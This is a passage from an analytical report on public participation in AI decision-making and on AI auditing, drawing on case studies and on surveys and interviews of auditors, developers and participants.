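Complaints from both sides don't prove that the code struck a good balance. Because the code is voluntary, companies had leverage that other participants lacked. If the drafters ignored several leading developers, those developers could refuse to sign, and the code would apply to less of the industry. A civil society group that was ignored could leave or criticise the result, but the code would still work as before. The drafters therefore would have had a reason to listen to companies even with equal access for every participant.

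However, the code still includes outside evaluation of the most capable models, with some exceptions, and Meta's refusal to sign suggests that the drafters didn't give the companies everything they wanted.

### Who could block, delay or amend the decision

The table shows what participants could do by right. In several of these cases organisers made changes voluntarily, which the last column includes.

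| Case | Participants' power over the decision | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | None; the company chose what to use | One principle in the training of Claude 3 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | None; staff reviewed proposals | Parts of the Model Spec; effect on models unclear |
| Meta, 2023 | None; advice only | No specific model change reported |
| Allegheny County | None; advice only | No change to the basic design reported |
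| Detroit, 2020 | Could speak before the council voted | Council extended the contract; an ordinance followed in 2021 |
| Oakland | Commission can delay a purchase; council decides | Legal conditions on surveillance technology and a ban on facial recognition |
| Amsterdam | None; advice only | City ended the pilot after poor results |
| EU code of practice | All could comment; developers could also refuse to sign | Several rounds of amendments |

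None of these processes gave ordinary participants a veto. The clearest effects came where participation led to a law, as in Oakland, or where a company wanted to make a change that required little sacrifice, as with Claude's disability principle. Such a change can still be good, but it is weak evidence of how a company would respond if the public asked it to give up an important product.

People can also gain influence by refusing to cooperate. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI's threat to their jobs, and their new contract prevented studios from requiring them to use AI to write. The studios hadn't consulted the writers about AI, but the writers had leverage because the studios needed scripts. Few people affected by AI have similar leverage. Rejected job applicants, for example, have almost nothing to withhold.

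### The case for participation

People who live with a system may know about harms that its designers would not think to measure. In Allegheny, the question of whether poverty should count as a sign of danger came from research with affected families, while the county's evaluations focused on accuracy and racial disparities. Participants can also bring skills that a developer lacks. Elmqvist and colleagues describe a project in which contributors, many without formal research training, helped build translation systems for more than 30 African languages.

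Participation can also make decisions more legitimate. People disagree about what a chatbot should say about politics, and technical skill can't settle the question. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that developers should look for principles that people widely consider fair, since nobody can identify the one true moral theory. A fair process may lead people to accept rules they would not have chosen themselves. This argument is stronger when participants can see how the organisers used their input. Participants in Anthropic's project could see this because the company published both the *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) and an account of its decisions.

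The strongest argument for participation is probably that it lets people contest a decision before it harms them. Lawsuits usually come after the harm. Williams, for example, could sue Detroit only after the police had arrested him. If a hearing can delay a purchase, opponents have time to find evidence, and officials have to explain their choice while they can still change it.

Consulting people and never responding can leave them worse off than not consulting them. After years of campaigning in Detroit, Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena regard the effect of being repeatedly heard and ignored as a harm in itself. One person's experience can't show how common this is, but it is a good reason not to invite people to meetings after a decision is final.

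### The doubts

#### Who represents the public?

Organisers of public participation exercises have to decide who counts as the public. Anthropic's sample excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, and OpenAI's excluded people who couldn't read English. Both choices made the exercises more practical, but AI may affect people in these groups even if they haven't used it.

*RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 AI projects that involved outside participants. Most recruited people who would use the system to make decisions or people who produced its data. One healthcare project, for example, consulted staff but not patients, who were harder to involve and less directly connected to the tool. Researchers usually chose whom to approach, and often documented the process poorly.

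People who have no direct relationship with the developer are even harder to represent. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, argue that people must be informed before they can meaningfully consent, and must be able to consent before they can have real influence. Someone whose old forum posts were used to train a model may not know it, and so can't meaningfully consent or have real influence. Surveying more people would not help unless they were also told how the system affected them.

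#### Do participants know enough?

Participants can judge whether a city should look for fraud among welfare applicants without understanding neural networks, but they need expert help to judge whether a fairness test is sound or a safeguard would stop a cyberattack. Anthropic's policy staff and their partners doubted that they could have trained their own models without close help from the people who had developed Constitutional AI, and outside groups would find it even harder.

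This is a good reason to divide the work. The public could decide which kinds of error are worse, for instance, and specialists could measure how often each occurs. Both contributions were useful in Amsterdam, where the Participation Council questioned the model's purpose and the pilot showed that the model also failed to meet the goals set for it.

The division is less clear in practice, because specialists often choose the question participants are asked. If an agency asks how accurate a tool should be, participants have little opportunity to say that it should not exist. An organiser can reduce this problem by including "do not use the system" among the options and publishing how many people chose it. Pandey and Saxena recommend that agencies publicly record demands not to deploy a system.

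#### Is it worth the cost?

A survey of 1,000 people is cheap for a large AI company, but continuing oversight costs much more because participants need time, advice and access to records. Oakland relied on nine volunteers to review technology for the whole city, and the EU code required participants to comment on long technical drafts within weeks. Companies could assign paid staff to commenting, while small organisations had to give up other work.

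Delay can also do harm. If a child-welfare tool would protect some children, a city that spends two more years consulting people goes without that protection in the meantime. Supporters of participation can reply that a bad tool is expensive, particularly after an agency has signed a long contract. How much delay is reasonable depends on how much harm a system could do and how easily the agency could reverse the decision.

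Participation is also difficult to scale. Elmqvist and colleagues concentrate on systems that organisations adapt for a particular community or profession. They largely set aside the training of the biggest models because local groups can't overcome the barriers of money and scale. A hospital and its nurses, for example, could agree on how to configure a tool even if neither could influence the underlying model. This focus is realistic, but it leaves the developer in control of many choices that affect every hospital.

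#### Can the powerful take over?

An organisation that pays for a process, selects the participants and writes the questions can often steer the result without rejecting anyone's opinion. The worst form of this is the participation washing that Sloane and colleagues describe. Organised interests can also dominate a process open to everyone, as critics of the EU code alleged, and a small group of campaigners could do the same in a city.

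Independent recruitment, published evidence and funding for groups without paid lobbyists would reduce the risk. So would a rule that the organiser must answer each major recommendation and explain any refusal. Companies could go further by letting a public panel delay a specified kind of release, or by requiring the panel's consent before such a release. None of the company trials described here gave a panel either power, so they can't show whether such a panel would make better decisions than the company, or whether the company would respect a decision it disliked.

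## What auditors, developers and participants report in surveys and interviews

Official records show what an organisation decided after an audit or a consultation, but rarely why, so researchers have surveyed and interviewed the people involved. Their answers need checking, because people may misremember events, describe what they wish had happened, or protect an employer or client.

### What happens to auditors' advice

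Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) identified 438 people at 189 organisations who worked on AI audits or closely related matters for *Who Audits the Auditors?*. They surveyed all 189 organisations and received 152 replies, mostly from the United States and Europe. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit.

These auditors mainly lacked power over the organisations they audited. Of the 43 who answered a question about unmet needs, 28 said the organisations wouldn't commit to fixing problems by a set date, and 23 said they couldn't require changes before a system's release. About 80% of auditors had recommended at least one change that the organisation didn't make, though the share of all recommendations refused may be much lower. The auditors' complaint fits some of the case records, such as X's refusal to carry out its auditor's recommendations on systemic risk.

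The auditors ranked cost and persuading organisations to have an audit at all as their two biggest barriers. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the auditing company Parity, said some legal teams believed they were safer not knowing how much their models discriminated. She may have misjudged their motives, but some employers in New York paid for bias audits and then declined to post them, as one would expect if she was right.

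The survey also found a gap between auditors' opinions and their documented practice. Among all respondents, 82% thought the law should require organisations to disclose at least key audit results. Of the 43 auditors asked for a link to their own audit process, only seven linked to any documentation and four to results. Of 46 auditors, 19 called it critical to involve the people most at risk of harm, but only two linked to a method that showed such involvement. Several auditors said client confidentiality prevented them from sharing anything, so the missing links don't prove that auditors were insincere or had consulted nobody.

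Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, interviewed 35 people who audit AI or build auditing tools, starting with their own professional contacts, and catalogued 390 auditing tools. More than 100 of the tools measured a system's performance, while only two helped auditors communicate their results. The catalogue, which doesn't depend on interviewees' memories, supports the auditors' view that the field has worked much more on finding problems than on getting anyone to act on them.

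### Access and legal risk

No in-house auditor in the 2022 survey reported lacking necessary data or technical access, but 58% of contractors and 50% of independent auditors did. These groups were very small, and the survey included only 11 independent auditors. One auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that the people companies let in are usually those "willing to say nice things" about the technology. If so, the auditors with the best access may be the least critical, and a survey of them would make access look easier than it is.

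A journalist in the same study preferred to work from outside, reasoning that insiders see only part of a system, while its outputs show how it affects real people. The controlled tests by Goyal and colleagues partly support this view, since outputs were enough to measure a fairness gap but not to detect manipulated answers.

Collecting outputs independently can be legally risky. Auditors feared that breaking a website's terms of service could count as a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court ruled that research into algorithmic discrimination doesn't violate the Act. A journalist told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that courts still disagreed and that the legal threat remained a concern in their work.

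Companies can also retaliate without going to court. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data donated by users. The company first suggested that a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission required this, then backtracked when the commission called the claim inaccurate. One of Ojewale's interviewees acknowledged that auditors had feared legal action more often than they had faced it. The fear still matters if it stops people from starting an audit, and interviews are one of the few ways to learn about audits that never happened.

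The problem seems to persist. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 call for a "safe harbour", a promise by companies not to sue researchers or cut off their access for testing models in good faith. The paper doesn't assess legal protection itself, so it can't show whether auditors are safer now than in 2022.

### How many auditors are there?

The number of AI auditors depends heavily on who is counted. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) cites a 2024 British government study that found 524 firms selling AI assurance, a broad term for audits and other checks on AI. They employed more than 12,500 people in this work, but only 84 of the firms specialised in it. These figures don't show how many people could competently test a hiring tool for age bias or a frontier model for sabotage. The number who could test for sabotage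 is probably far smaller. METR, for example, has only about 35 staff.

The number of published audits can also be misleading. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed work on audits of whole AI systems rather than single models. More than 66% of the audits were only concepts or proposals, and over half of the documents named no specific role for an auditor.

There is no agreed test of competence either. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, interviewed 15 people with experience of AI assurance, testing, standards or training. They agreed that auditors need technical knowledge, familiarity with the law and experience of managing risk, but not on how much of each or who should certify it. Some doubted that certification would improve audits much. Respondents to the 2022 survey also ranked formal accreditation near the bottom of 13 possible regulations. Auditors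 have an interest in avoiding tests they might fail, but the case of Gujarat's pollution auditors, who were certified and still filed false reports, gives the sceptics some support.

ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, specifies who may audit and certify a company's system for managing AI. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, it covers auditors' impartiality but not the reliability of their evidence or whether they rely on the same AI components as the system they audit. The certificate covers a company's procedures and paperwork, not how its AI systems behave. An auditor could therefore qualify under this standard without knowing how to test a hiring tool.

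#### Money and geography

Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 published audits and assessments of deployed AI systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia in ten years, although researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the main obstacle is money, because people learn to audit when someone pays for audits. Auditors appeared quickly in New York and Europe, which supports this argument. But their organisation, Eticas, carries out audits and would benefit if funders required more of them.

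Their count also leaves out confidential work, such as two still-unpublished audits that Eticas completed in Latin America. One examined a child-welfare model that scored 3.9 million children, and Eticas says the model in practice detected poverty. This resembles the objection to Allegheny County's tool, but outsiders can't examine the report to check Eticas's claim.

Adan and colleagues used documents rather than interviews to examine 12 African AI evaluation projects. They asked who designed each evaluation and who controlled the computers, data, money and access to models. Only two projects gave African researchers a high degree of independence, and in both the researchers controlled the design and the resources. Researchers who controlled only the design had at most partial independence. This result follows partly from the paper's definition of independence, which includes the ability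 to run and repeat tests.

All 12 projects relied on temporary resources. One depended on five separate short-term sources of computing, so its researchers couldn't count on being able to test the next generation of models. A yes-or-no survey question about access to computing would not have revealed this uncertainty.

Adan and colleagues also studied three joint tests by government AI safety institutes. In 2025, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing, but the documents don't show that it ran any models. Canada, a much richer country, had no documented role in running models either, so national income alone doesn't explain the division of work. The documents can't show whether either institute wanted a bigger role, but interviews with their staff might.

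### Why companies consult people

For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues studied how commercial AI labs involve the public. They sent 47 personal invitations, posted two messages on online boards, and interviewed nine people from AI companies and three outside experts. Twelve of the people they invited explicitly declined, a couple of them citing burnout.

Many of those who agreed to be interviewed were already interested in participation, yet most could describe few projects at their own companies. They most often mentioned consulting outside experts, usually about a product's design or usability. The researchers concluded that labs made little use of public participation and gave participants no power over decisions. The interviewees' enthusiasm makes this conclusion more convincing, because they had good reason to mention good examples. But those at large companies may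 not have known what other teams were doing.

In a later study with a larger sample, *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. They asked most of their questions about one specific system that each person had worked on, which makes it harder to answer with general ideals. They recruited 99 respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the rest through their own online networks. They couldn't select AI workers directly on Prolific, so they used related skills and screening questions. About a quarter of the respondents had less than a year's experience in AI.

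Respondents could choose several reasons for consulting people:

- 58% wanted to understand people's needs, and 52% their concerns.
- 48% wanted to make the system easier to use.
- 41% wanted it to fit customers' expectations better.
- 28% wanted to meet legal requirements.
- 11% wanted to give the people affected some control.

A better product was therefore a much more common aim than shared power. Kallina and colleagues class the first four of these answers as commercial, counting legal compliance as a commercial interest, and most of their interviewees described consultation as a way to satisfy clients or sell the product. But this label is debatable for the most popular answers, because a company that asks about people's concerns may also want to avoid harming them. The 11% figure is clearer, and it contrasts with the guidance on responsible AI that the researchers reviewed, in which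 26 of 29 organisations recommended participation as a way to redistribute power over decisions.

Survey respondents also reported whom each system would affect and whom the developers had involved. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Group | Respondents who expected the system to affect it | How many of them had involved it |
|---|---|---|
| End users | 97 | 60 (62%) |
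| Affected people who don't use the system | 42 | 6 (14%) |
| The general public | 37 | 3 (8%) |

For a hiring tool, recruiters would be in the first row and job applicants probably in the second. Kallina and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that developers involved a group more often when they expected to affect it. They could easily have missed a real difference, because the last two rows contain so few cases. The survey provides much stronger evidence that developers rarely involve people outside their user base.

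Participants also had less influence because they were involved late. Eight of the ten interviewees said that most outside involvement came when there was already something to show, and none had worked out a system's purpose together with users or affected people. Delgado and co-authors found the same pattern in their research on AI projects, so faulty memory is a less likely explanation for the interviewees' accounts.

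#### When companies dislike the answer

One person in the 2023 interviews recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Another, in the later study, described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". These accounts show that this kind of pressure exists, but not how common it is. People who are frustrated with their employer may also be more likely to agree to an interview.

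Accounts differ on whether publicity influences companies. In the 2022 survey, 89% of respondents agreed that companies act on ethical problems only under public pressure. But one industry interviewee told Groves and colleagues that five years of bad headlines hadn't affected their company's share price or revenue. Both could be true, since managers may fear a scandal even if past ones cost them little. The transparency index suggests that outside attention can at least change what companies disclose.

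Many of the industry interviewees in 2023 thought regulation would help. The later survey somewhat supports this view, since respondents who consulted people for legal reasons tended to rank those reasons highly. But companies could satisfy a law that merely required consultation by running a usability test shortly before launch. To have more effect, the law would probably have to specify whom companies must consult and how early.

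### What participants say

Most of these studies asked organisers about participation, not the people who took part. For instance, Kim and colleagues contacted ten researchers they already knew of and interviewed five. They concluded from the researchers' accounts alone that a project's results depend heavily on the relationships between researchers and participants. They accept that later studies need to include community groups.

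The wider public seems to want oversight. Groves and colleagues cite earlier research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, which found that people want AI in critical areas such as healthcare to meet high standards of accountability and transparency. The finding doesn't show whether they would prefer an independent auditor, a stronger regulator or a vote of their own. Respondents to the 2022 survey ranked compulsory audits as the most important regulation, followed by telling people when an algorithm makes decisions about them. But the respondents were auditors, researchers and campaigners, so the survey doesn't show what people subject to those decisions, such as rejected job applicants, think.

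Several auditors told Ojewale and colleagues that participants deserve fair compensation, though practice varies. In 2021, Twitter offered cash prizes to people who could demonstrate harm in its photo-cropping code. One of the African projects relied on volunteers to label its data, which limited how much the project could do. Prizes are a poor way to pay welfare recipients or job applicants for describing what happened to them, because only the winners are paid and people with technical skills are more likely to win.

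Participation also takes time. One industry interviewee said that real participation requires a company to invest in people before it needs something from them. Without that investment, participants may wear out, as Tawana Petty did in Detroit, and organisers who lose touch with those who gave up may never hear from them.

Participants may also not know how much influence they had. A member of an applicants' panel can report that the employer listened politely, but not whether the vendor changed the tool. The head of internal audit at a social media company, who was better placed to know, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that workshops had led to a few small product changes but never, in their experience, to a change in a model, its code or its data. Such changes do happen, and Claude 3's disability principle is one example.
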